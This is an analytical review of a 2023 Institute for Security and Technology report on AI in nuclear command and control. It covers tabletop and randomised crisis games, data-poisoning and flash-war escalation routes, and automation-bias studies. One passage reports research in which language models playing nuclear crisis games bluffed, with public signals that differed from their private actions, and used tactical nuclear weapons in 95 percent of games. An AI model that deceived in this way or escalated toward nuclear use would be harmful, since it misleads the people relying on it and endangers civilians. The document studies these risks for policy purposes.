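# The Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 report on AI in nuclear command and control

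## The report and where AI enters nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack, support its leaders' decisions and send orders to its forces. Automation has been part of NC3 since the 1950s. The newer question is how machine learning, software that derives its rules from data, affects such a system, especially when a hostile state knows the software is there and attacks it.

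In February 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published a study of that question by Alexa Wehsener, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* examines ways in which AI inside NC3 could push a crisis towards nuclear use, and collects steps that states could take to lower the risk. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance sponsored the work, and Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, helped with the research. The bureau also asked the research organisation CNA for a parallel study. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) covers American, Russian and Chinese uses of AI.

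Senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office took part in the IST project, alongside AI researchers, many of them specialists in AI safety. They met in roundtables, in workshops on both US coasts and in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk their way through an invented crisis. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, so the report attributes no view to a named person or institution. It also expresses regret that such discussions lack Chinese and Russian voices.

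The report addresses a narrow gap in earlier research. Previous studies had described the weaknesses of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems at length, but had seldom considered the conditions under which an adversary would exploit them. They also seldom went beyond the guess that an attack on these systems would probably escalate a conflict, leaving open how far and by what route. The report therefore has four aims: to understand why nuclear-armed states would want machine learning in NC3, what new avenues of attack it would open, how it might destabilise a crisis at different stages, and which confidence-building measures (steps short of a treaty, such as declarations and hotlines) could help.

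### What the system has to guarantee

NC3 has to satisfy two competing demands. Positive control means that the weapons can be launched whenever the legitimate authority orders it. Negative control means that nobody can use them otherwise, whether by accident or without permission. Specialists call the combination the "always/never" requirement. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer that IST prepared for a later workshop, lists typical measures for each. Hardened communications and launch authority delegated in advance support positive control, while electronic locks and the rule that two people must act together support negative control. Many such measures strengthen one kind of control but weaken the other. For example, a commander who has been given launch authority in advance can retaliate even if the capital is destroyed, but can also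 start a war alone.

False alarms are the classic threat to the "never" half. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, retells the best-known case, from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles in flight at its highest level of confidence. The United States guards against such errors with dual phenomenology, which requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. For example, a satellite may detect the heat of a rocket plume, and a radar must then detect the rocket. The rule works because the two kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons.

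AI could weaken that protection even if the rule stays in place. If one model processes both the satellite and radar feeds and returns a single assessment, there are still two sensors, but a fault in the model affects both feeds. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, lists three main risk factors: the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure, the role left to humans, and the balance between AI-enabled offence and defence. The possibility of a shared fault is one reason to take the first factor seriously.

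NC3 also has no clear boundary. Some estimates put the number of American systems above 200, and Saltini and colleagues point out that most of them carry conventional military traffic as well as nuclear. The Air Force alone owns over 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and these depend on many networks and sensors that nobody classes as NC3. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. An adversary who disables a satellite to win a conventional battle may also blind a nuclear warning system, and the victim may be unable to tell which effect was intended. Entanglement also means that AI can influence nuclear decisions through a conventional network that no nuclear authority has reviewed.

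### Four points of entry

Wehsener and colleagues divide the work of NC3 into four functions: early warning, decision support, target identification and the implementation of orders.

Early warning has the longest history of automation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it from a 1950s air-defence network, whose computers processed radar data, to the satellites that could detect missile plumes automatically by the 1970s. Machine learning would classify sensor data, combine sources too large and messy for people to read together, and flag departures from an adversary's usual behaviour, such as preparations to invade a neighbour. Its advocates expect faster and more accurate warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an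 object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Similar tools could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past ones, or detect broken sensors, which matters because technical failures caused several past false alarms.

Analysts and leaders often see only an AI system's output, so they cannot tell which data produced it or whether an adversary has tampered with that data. Models are also brittle. They can fail badly when conditions differ from those they were trained on, and no one has a record of a real nuclear attack to train them with. Agahi adds that even with better sensors, the software may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a detected launch is a threat.

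Decision support ranges from software that merges and displays information, through software that recommends alert levels or strike options, to automatic response. American systems are near the cautious end. Saltini and colleagues describe tools that characterise an incoming attack from raw sensor feeds, track the readiness of nuclear forces and compose authenticated launch messages once a human has decided. AI is attractive because it could provide better information sooner, when minutes matter. Hays imagines something like a near-real-time war game that would let staff test how an adversary might react to a given move. The risks include opaque reasoning, badly specified objectives and new targets for hackers. Hays also warns that predictive software might propose a pre-emptive strike faster than political leaders could examine the idea. Wehsener and colleagues are not quite consistent about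 automation. They write that US decision support aims at better information and not at automated decisions, but in the next sentence they count "replacing humans in the decision making loop" among the ways of delivering it.

The extreme case is Perimetr, a Soviet-era system meant to guarantee retaliation even after a strike on the leadership. Wehsener and colleagues think it could reach full automation, although people generally remain in the loop. They also think it probably relies on "AI-driven software" to recognise an attack from combined sensor readings. That is a generous use of the term for a Cold War design, and it shows how much ordinary automation they count as AI. Perimetr's present status is uncertain. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as believing it operational, and describes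 it as able to launch missiles automatically. Open sources do not establish how far a human operator can still prevent a launch.

In target identification, AI would find potential targets, rank them and weigh factors such as weather, defences and likely civilian deaths. This would most help a state that wants to change targets quickly during a war instead of working from a fixed list. The report lists no separate weakness for this function, but one can be inferred from the later primer by Saltini and colleagues. In the arrangement they describe, targeting draws on the outputs of both early warning and decision support, so an error in either can lead to a mistaken target recommendation. The US military has already used AI in conventional war, to analyse intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi presents the strike of 28 February on a school in Minab, which killed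 more than 150 people, as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has adequately verified.

Implementation begins once a leader has decided. AI could send the order to submarines, silos and bombers faster, and Hays expects it to detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than any operator could. But the digital components that replace analogue ones bring their own vulnerabilities. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges although their network had no internet connection, and advise designers to assume that an intruder is already inside. Hays also observes that a system tuned for speed may work against the electronic locks on American weapons, which are designed to slow the launch process, leaving time for a last human check.

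Experts at the project's first San Francisco workshop listed more benefits than these functions suggest: physical security of weapons, resistance to jamming, air defence, navigation without GPS, better weather data for targeting, image processing that detects weapon movements, planning, cyber offence and defence, and decision support. Many of these uses are far removed from the launch decision, and some would make nuclear war less likely, because a state that trusts its communications to survive has less reason to fire early. The same experts also warned of shorter decision times, less certain communication and a growing, uncritical reliance on the software, so their views don't support a blanket verdict for or against AI in NC3.

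### China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom

Wehsener and colleagues expect China to use AI first in early warning and defence. Chinese planners have worried since the split with the Soviet Union about an attack that their sensors would miss. Wehsener and colleagues think China's no-first-use policy also makes integration more likely, because a state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first depends on its forces surviving or escaping a first strike. They point to Chinese companies' satellites, which process data on board with AI chips, as technology that could migrate into warning systems. Saltini and colleagues note that China also has less old equipment to work around. China's nuclear forces have since grown. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the arsenal at around 620 warheads in 2026 and reported that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into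 three new silo fields by January. Silos are fixed targets, so this growth increases both the value of fast warning and the damage a false warning could do.

According to the 2023 report, Russia is interested in AI for early warning, missile defence, Perimetr, and unmanned delivery systems such as the Poseidon torpedo. It fears both missing a real attack and detecting one that isn't happening, and it worries about corrupted data, so it has reasons both to want AI and to distrust it. The report also doubted Russia's AI capacity, because the war in Ukraine had driven away talent and investment.

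The report says very little about France and Britain. French law lets the state keep nuclear documents secret indefinitely, and the authors could report almost nothing about AI in the French system. One of their references for RAMSES, the French nuclear communications network, is a conference paper about an imaging radar with the same name. Britain's deterrent rests on submarines whose commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case London is destroyed. The report suggests that AI could help a crew judge whether London has been destroyed, but it presents this as something "one can imagine", not as a British plan.

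These assessments rely heavily on papers from 2019, many of them from IST's own series of country profiles. That series also covered India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so it is odd that the 2023 report cites those profiles in a footnote but assesses none of the four countries. The omission is serious because small arsenals and short missile flight times leave some of these states the least room for error. Later work has begun to fill the gap. Saltini and colleagues remark that India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to the political leadership, which raises the danger of a single point of failure. Saalman (2026) compares India fully with China and the United States in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, and Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed all nine nuclear-armed states in a September 2026 podcast, *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive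 Dynamics*. Governments have helped little. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about national positions, and even about what states mean by a "human in the loop".

### The American picture since 2023, and newer models

The evidence on the United States is better but still mixed. In 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. They relied on statements by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and on the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratory work is weak support, since it involves research and risk evaluation rather than the operation of a warning centre. In January 2026 Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote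 in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though AI was entering NC3 cybersecurity.

In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. In the same month, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find threats that analysts miss. These accounts are consistent with AI arriving mostly through the systems that surround and feed NC3, rather than through a decision to automate its core. Entanglement makes it easy for AI to enter this way and hard to monitor when it does.

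The kind of AI under discussion has changed more than its place in NC3. Wehsener and colleagues considered only machine learning and automation that was available in 2023 or likely to be deployed soon. Mishra and Reiner (2025) changed that scope in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer for an IST workshop in April 2025. They describe the AI used in NC3 so far as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task and cannot apply its knowledge to another. Much of it follows explicit rules, and nuclear planners have favoured systems whose reasoning they can inspect, predict and verify. One example is Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors for the command that defends North American airspace.

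The workshop was to consider models that handle text, images and sensor data together, plan over many steps and act through other software, sometimes as teams of specialised agents. Mishra and Reiner expected such systems, within four or five years, to integrate intelligence in real time and to generate and compare courses of action in seconds. They deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They labelled this scope "narrow/specialized AI", which is an awkward term for the flexible, general tools they describe because the old category no longer fits what militaries can buy.

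A team of AI agents that reads the sensors, assesses the threat and drafts the options also fits poorly into the four-part scheme of 2023. That scheme assumes a separate tool for each function, with a human or at least an interface in between, where someone can check the previous stage's output and the reasons for it. A team of agents has no such stopping points unless its designers build them in. Mishra and Reiner list several obstacles that may slow adoption. Military training data is scarce, and no one has yet solved how to make agents resist deliberate deception, operate safely when communications fail and reason in a trustworthy way in military use. It is doubtful that these obstacles will delay deployment in the surrounding conventional networks as much as in NC3 itself, given how quickly AI entered targeting in the war with Iran.

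## How the tabletop exercise was built and what it can show

Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise called BOUNDAR(ies) to see how these uses of AI might affect a crisis. The players acted as national security advisers to a political leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They discussed whether to develop and deploy AI systems for nuclear purposes, and how to respond when AI already in use threatened to make the crisis worse. The organisers wanted players to make choices that had stakes within the game, rather than discuss AI policy in general.

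### The six rounds

The exercise had four main rounds and two half-rounds, numbered 1.5 and 3.5. Each main round gave AI a larger role, and each half-round brought in the adversary.

Round 1 covered the first integration of AI into nuclear systems. In round 1.5 a rival matched the players' AI and tried to outdo it, so a country might rush a system into service for fear of falling behind. Round 2 merged the outputs of the new tools into one data stream. In round 3 that stream fed a decision-support algorithm, so an error from an early sensor tool could reach the leader as advice. In round 3.5 the adversary attacked the algorithm. Round 4 added targeting, with invented tools such as CasX, meant to reduce casualties, and DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation.

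The order follows the adoption of the technology, since a country can't fuse AI outputs it doesn't have, and an adversary gains little by attacking decision support that nobody relies on. The sequence covers three of the four NC3 functions the report describes. It stops before the transmission of launch orders, so the exercise didn't test the use of AI in implementation, the fourth function.

Because the rounds build on each other, players reached round 4 having already spent a session imagining attacks on their own systems. That experience may have shaped their view of the targeting tools as much as the tools themselves did. The later rounds also assume that AI is in place, and Wehsener and colleagues don't explain what happened if players turned it down in round 1. Their chart of the rounds dates from the initial design of the game, so it shows the plan, which the session may not have followed.

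### Four design choices and their costs

Fictional countries let officials speak without revealing secrets and discourage players from replaying a familiar rivalry. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) gives both reasons for inventing the states in its own, much larger crisis game. Even so, 59 percent of that game's players had a real country in mind, though they named many different ones. For IST's exercise, the greater drawback is lost context. Its players considered geography, alliances and domestic politics no less important than the technology, but the report describes none of these for its four countries, so readers can't judge whether the crisis resembled one over Taiwan, one between India and Pakistan, or neither.

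IST also seated AI researchers with the officials. Wehsener and colleagues think this was especially valuable because the researchers knew which questions to ask, and they believe that a group of decision makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. This limits how far the findings apply to a real crisis, when a president's advisers may not include a machine learning specialist.

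The Chatham House Rule encouraged candour, but it prevents readers from knowing what kind of person held each opinion. They cannot tell, for example, whether a worry about data poisoning came from an engineer who had tried it or a diplomat who had just heard of it, which makes the worry harder to assess.

The last choice was to rely on discussion instead of scored moves. Discussion brings out people's reasons, which a list of moves would not show. But the report doesn't give the number of players, so "some participants" could mean two people or twenty. It also includes no log of the players' decisions and no measure of escalation. Wehsener and colleagues promise "full design documentation" in an appendix, but the appendix contains only the scales of confidence-building measures. They also promise the research questions behind each scenario but print only the chart of rounds. They report no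 Chinese or Russian participants.

The exercise can therefore show that well-informed people thought of certain dangers when faced with this crisis, but not how common those reactions would be or that AI caused them. The report's summary overstates the results when it says that the exercise, with the interviews and panels, "validated many well-established risks".

Andrew Reddie, one of the report's authors, had already written about these limits with Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022). *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* explains that seminar-style games can't establish causes because organisers almost never repeat them with the same scenario and starting conditions, so nobody can separate the effect of one factor from the effects of the others. The paper's example is an earlier tabletop exercise about an AI arms race.

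By their account, an experimental game needs random assignment of players, repeatability, control over the one factor under study, systematic recording and a neutral design that does not push players towards an answer. BOUNDAR(ies) put players in situations chosen because theory links them to instability, and its organisers were pleased that players kept proposing ways to build confidence in AI, "as we had hoped". That is reasonable for a workshop meant to generate policy ideas but would be a flaw in an experiment.

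In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) uses experimental games to study AI and nuclear decisions. He cites IST's exercise as a useful model of a structured simulation that can produce meaningful insights, but notes that it was "not specifically experimental wargaming".

### Games that can test cause and effect

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games as a randomised trial in early 2023, around the time IST published. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned the extent of Purple's AI capabilities.

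Purple followed a script that escalated in every round whatever the players did, so both groups faced the same events. After an initial standoff, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases, killing four Green advisers. It then launched conventional attacks across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Players picked their responses from menus of 24 options and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

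The groups differed in how hard they struck back in the last round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose limited strikes, while players without that knowledge chose heavier conventional attacks, arguing that a show of strength would make up for what they didn't know. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools, in the force of their first responses, in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or in their ratings of nuclear risk in either of the later rounds.

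CSIS takes the lack of other differences as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design can't support that conclusion, because Purple had AI in both versions of the game. The trial tested the effect of ignorance about a rival's AI. The percentages for the first round imply about 13 players in each group, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the members of a group talked to each other, so their choices were not independent. The one positive result may be due to chance. Even if the briefing had made no difference, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would yield at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and suggests adding other conditions, such as a rival with no AI.

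Even so, the result is relevant to IST's round 1.5, in which a rival's AI matches the players'. What players know about the rival's system may affect how strongly they retaliate, and Wehsener and colleagues don't report what their players were told about it.

The experiment by Schneider and colleagues is closer to IST's round 3.5, because it concerned attacks on NC3. It involved 580 players in 115 teams at eleven locations. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an "exploit", a cyber tool that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams in the second were told that their own NC3 was vulnerable because the neighbour had such a tool. Teams in the third had both the exploit and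 the vulnerability, and teams in the fourth had neither.

Every team wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 possible actions. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. No team used nuclear weapons in response. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

| Team's condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
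|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerability alone tended to make players more cautious, contrary to the common fear that a state will fire early if it doubts that its command system will survive. Some players explained that they weren't sure their weapons would still work. Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous. Teams used it to open the way for conventional attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, and in the second scenario over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

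Vulnerability also led many teams to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or propose automating the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on its NC3. This effect was less visible but matters more for AI, because it suggests that automation may be a response to the threat of attack as well as a source of new weaknesses. IST's round 3.5 was a good opportunity to look for this reaction, but the report doesn't say whether the players considered it.

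This evidence also has limits. Only 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the contrast in the last column rests on about ten teams at most. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber tool stronger than they thought likely in reality, to test whether even an extreme capability would matter. Each scenario had one move and no reply from an opponent. No team received advice from an AI system, so the experiment can't show how players would have responded to such advice.

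Still larger samples usually mean less expert players. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 online games to test whether low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Players had only high-yield weapons in 209 games and both types in the other 216. Many players came from a university laboratory and an online marketplace for paid tasks, not from government. In the researchers' survey experiment on the same question, the specialised weapons increased escalation, but the effect was weaker in the game. The choice of method can therefore change the answer, which is a reason not to base a policy on a single exercise.

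A newer approach replaces the human players with language models. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so researchers could see when a model bluffed. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Researchers can repeat such games at little expense and record every move. But the games test models in command, and IST wanted to know how officials behave when a model advises them.

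### IST's change of method in 2025

IST did not turn to experiments when it took up the subject again. On 10 April 2025 it brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives to Washington for a day of scenario planning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the full exercise, which starts from two uncertainties: how far states will integrate AI into NC3, and what international rules will govern it. From these IST built four possible worlds:

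- In the "AI Stability Zone", AI is widespread, but after several near misses most nuclear-armed states have agreed on limits.
- In the "AI Arms Race", states deploy AI just as widely without shared rules or safety standards.
- In "Human-Controlled Stability", states confine AI to supporting work such as logistics and maintenance.
- In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea integrate AI aggressively.

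Two uncertainties with two values each would normally produce four worlds, including one with little AI and weak rules. IST replaced that one with an uneven world in which only some states practise restraint. This was probably a good decision, because it makes participants ask whether such restraint can last. Groups had to name eight to ten decisions or events before 2030 that would lead to their world. They then considered how that world would affect strategic warning, targeting and decision support.

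The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) describes an exercise that is much easier to inspect than the one in 2023. The exercise uses real countries, and the report prints every discussion question. It also names several participants, including a former head of US Strategic Command and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. It does not give the groups' answers. In his summary, Philip Reiner says that military purchasing can't keep up with innovation and that NC3 operators distrust the new tools and their data, but that AI will probably gradually enter many subsystems anyway.

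The scenarios can't be used to test whether AI is destabilising, because they take its effects as given. In the description of the arms race, AI already shortens decision times and raises the risk of pre-emptive strikes, and participants are told not to "fight the scenario". The method is suited to finding policies that would work in several futures.

### What a repeat would need to record

A repeat of BOUNDAR(ies) could keep the same rounds but produce much stronger evidence by randomising the stated source of the advice. Every team would receive the same assessment of the crisis, but half would be told it came from human analysts and half that it came from an AI system. Comparing the two groups would measure the gap in trust that Wehsener and colleagues noticed but could not quantify.

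The organisers would need to record each player's private judgement before the advice and again after it, but before the group discussion, along with the time taken and the team's final decision on a fixed scale of escalation. They would also need to record whether the advice was correct, so that they could tell sensible doubt from prejudice against machines. In round 3.5 they could corrupt the data for only some teams, then count how many of those teams noticed and how many false alarms the other teams raised.

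Future exercises should record each player's nationality, seniority and technical background. Running some sessions without AI researchers would test IST's belief that their presence changed the results. The data can be published without revealing players' identities, as Schneider and colleagues did when they released theirs for others to reanalyse.

Recruiting enough players is the harder problem. Suppose 10 percent of teams escalate in one condition and 30 percent in the other. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 60 teams per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With two conditions and five players to a team, that means about 600 people, roughly as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in total. No organiser will get 600 senior officials, so a more practical plan would run the large experiment with mid-career staff and students, then give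 the same materials to a few teams of officials to see whether they reason differently.

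## How a crisis could escalate, and how far players trusted machine advice

Wehsener and colleagues describe several ways AI in NC3 could worsen a crisis. They scatter the steps across their summary, introduction, exercise findings and safety chapter, but the steps form four causal chains when put in order. Players supplied some of the links, and the rest come from the authors or earlier writing. The report does not show players following any chain from beginning to end.

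### Four routes to escalation

A race to adopt AI could lead to escalation if a state that fears a rival will get AI first puts its own system into service before testing it fully, and the system then makes an error in a crisis. The report's summary lists "first mover advantage" among well-established risks. The concern about inadequate testing came from players, who worried that adversaries would skip reliability tests to get their systems online. Scientists and engineers in the project thought that any government in such a race would probably cut corners. The step from error to escalation is the least developed. The report mentions miscalculation and accidents, but doesn't specify which error, in which part of NC3, would move a leader to act.

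In the second chain, an adversary poisons the data that a system learns from or receives. Leaders may believe the false picture and respond to an attack that isn't happening, or they may suspect tampering and stop believing anything, including a true warning. Players dwelt on this danger more than the others. They kept asking how they could know their systems hadn't been poisoned, especially when they depended on a single fused stream of data, and they foresaw leaders trusting the system when it was wrong and doubting it when it was right. Some proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but they didn't settle whether that was technically possible. The summary calls the attacker's gain a "liar's dividend", a term that elsewhere refers to how easily people dismiss true evidence once they know that fakes exist. An attacker who wants to paralyse leaders may therefore need only a believable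 rumour that the data has been corrupted.

The third chain is a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other before leaders can step in, much as trading algorithms have set one another off in stock market "flash crashes". The term is older than the report, which discusses it in the safety chapter, not among the exercise findings. Participants did say that AI in NC3 should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. A flash war requires both sides to automate their responses as well as their warnings. The report identifies no state that has clearly done so with nuclear weapons, so this chain is more plausible for the conventional and cyber systems around NC3.

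The last chain is the Cold War fear of "use them or lose them", in which commanders who doubt that their forces or communications will survive feel pressure to fire early. Wehsener and colleagues argue in their introduction that spoofed data and hacked networks could add to this pressure, but they don't report any player saying so. The crisis game by Schneider and colleagues partly contradicts them. Vulnerability alone tended to make teams more cautious, though it also led many to delegate launch authority. Doubt about NC3 may therefore raise the risk of an unauthorised launch before it leads a leader to launch early.

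### Two alarms from one source

This example uses hypothetical numbers, not data from a real warning system, to show how much damage a shared fault can do. Suppose the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000. Each sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when there is no attack.

In a million such moments there would be 100 attacks. One sensor would detect 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so its alarms would be correct in 95 of 10,094 cases, or about 0.9 percent. Two independent sensors would both detect about 90 of the attacks but both raise a false alarm only about 100 times. When both raise an alarm, they would be correct in about 90 of 190 cases, or 47 percent.

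Now suppose both alarms come from one corrupted data stream. The second alarm is a copy of the first and adds almost no evidence, so the chance of an attack is still about 0.9 percent. The user, who believes two sensors agree, still reads 47 percent. If an adversary forged the alarm, even 0.9 percent may be too high.

If the second sensor repeats even 10 percent of the first one's false alarms, instead of the 1 percent expected by chance, the probability of an attack after two alarms drops from 47 percent to about 8 percent. The American rule requiring two kinds of sensor therefore depends on keeping their data separate until a person compares them.

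The starting probability matters too. In a crisis, leaders may already think an attack fairly likely:

| Warning received | Prior chance 1 in 10,000 | Prior chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.9% | 49% |
| Two independent alarms | 47% | 99% |
| Two alarms from one corrupted stream | 0.9% | 49% |

With the higher prior, the same corrupted stream makes an even chance of attack look almost certain. A leader can also make the opposite mistake, wrongly suspecting that two independent alarms share a source and so treating a 47 percent chance of attack as 0.9 percent, which is the paralysis that players feared.

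### What players did with the tools

Players had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones, which Wehsener and colleagues call perhaps the most pronounced result of their study. Some players explained that decision makers have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. They also said that a machine, unlike a person, can't explain its judgement. Several others answered that people may overrate human sources too, which is a serious objection because distrusting a machine helps only if the alternative is better.

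AI researchers questioned whether the fictional tools were realistic. Policymakers were uneasy about the same tools because they found them hard to understand, and they couldn't tell realistic systems from unrealistic ones.

Even so, players were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis to measure the systems' accuracy. Some would test a system this way without acting on its output, and some suggested telling the adversary that the tools were still in development. This compromise is still risky. A crisis may reveal that a system raises false alarms, but without a real attack, no one can tell whether the system would detect one. Officials can't easily ignore an alarming output once they have seen it, and the adversary can't check that they do. Some players also wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, so players who distrusted AI did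 not always favor military restraint.

Players found the targeting tool CasX, which estimated casualties, fairly unproblematic. DialY, which estimated escalation, was far more controversial, and some players thought it better suited to non-nuclear operations or to suggesting ways to lower the risk. The report doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that analysts can check the inputs to a casualty estimate, such as population and weapon yield, while an escalation estimate depends on an adversary's intentions. CasX still deserved more suspicion than it got, because a low casualty estimate can make a nuclear strike look acceptable.

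One technical expert argued that the safety of a tool depends on how people use its output. If software identifies a convoy of trucks as mobile missile launchers, an analyst who treats this as a hypothesis will look for other evidence before reporting launchers. But an analyst who already suspects launchers may take the output as confirmation and stop looking, so any error would go unnoticed. Technical participants generally thought the first use easier to defend. In a nuclear crisis, people may not have time to check a hypothesis and could easily treat it as fact.

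The exercise also revealed two meanings of "explainability". AI researchers use the word for technical methods that show what drove a model's output: examining the training data, building a model whose workings people can follow, or reconstructing the reasons afterwards. Policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. An official who hears that a system is explainable may therefore expect a clear account of its reasoning, when the engineer can only list the inputs that most influenced the output. Wehsener and colleagues expect these meanings to conflict if leaders rely heavily on AI in a decision about nuclear use.

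### Distrust and automation bias

The players who distrusted the machines also worried about automation bias. They feared that decision makers would overestimate the accuracy of a system's output, especially compared with traditional intelligence. This was a prediction about other people, since the players themselves were distrustful. The report's evidence for their distrust is what they said in discussion, not a count of the advice they accepted.

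*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an IST survey of 111 national security practitioners and other experts, conducted between April and July. Of the 42 who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, half were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3, 21 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. Asked to rank the risks, 62 percent put automation bias under time pressure in their top three, 62 percent included erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, and 52 percent included limited transparency.

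These figures show that automation bias worries informed people, but they don't measure how often it happens. IST recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals, and all were based in the United States. The 62 percent represents 26 of the 42 respondents, who chose from a list IST had written. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

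Horowitz and Kahn (2023) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, and could change their answer after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short briefing on AI might therefore replace an official's distrust with too much trust. The study provides little evidence about real experts, however, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered its AI knowledge questions correctly.

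A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample, of similar age and education, on the same task. Participants identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent.

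Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If the analysis included all of those rounds, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were already right and had no reason to switch. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

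The comparison between human and machine advisers is more relevant to IST's finding. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds after AI advice and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst. Among members of the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the gap in trust that IST's players expressed did not appear in this quick, repetitive task.

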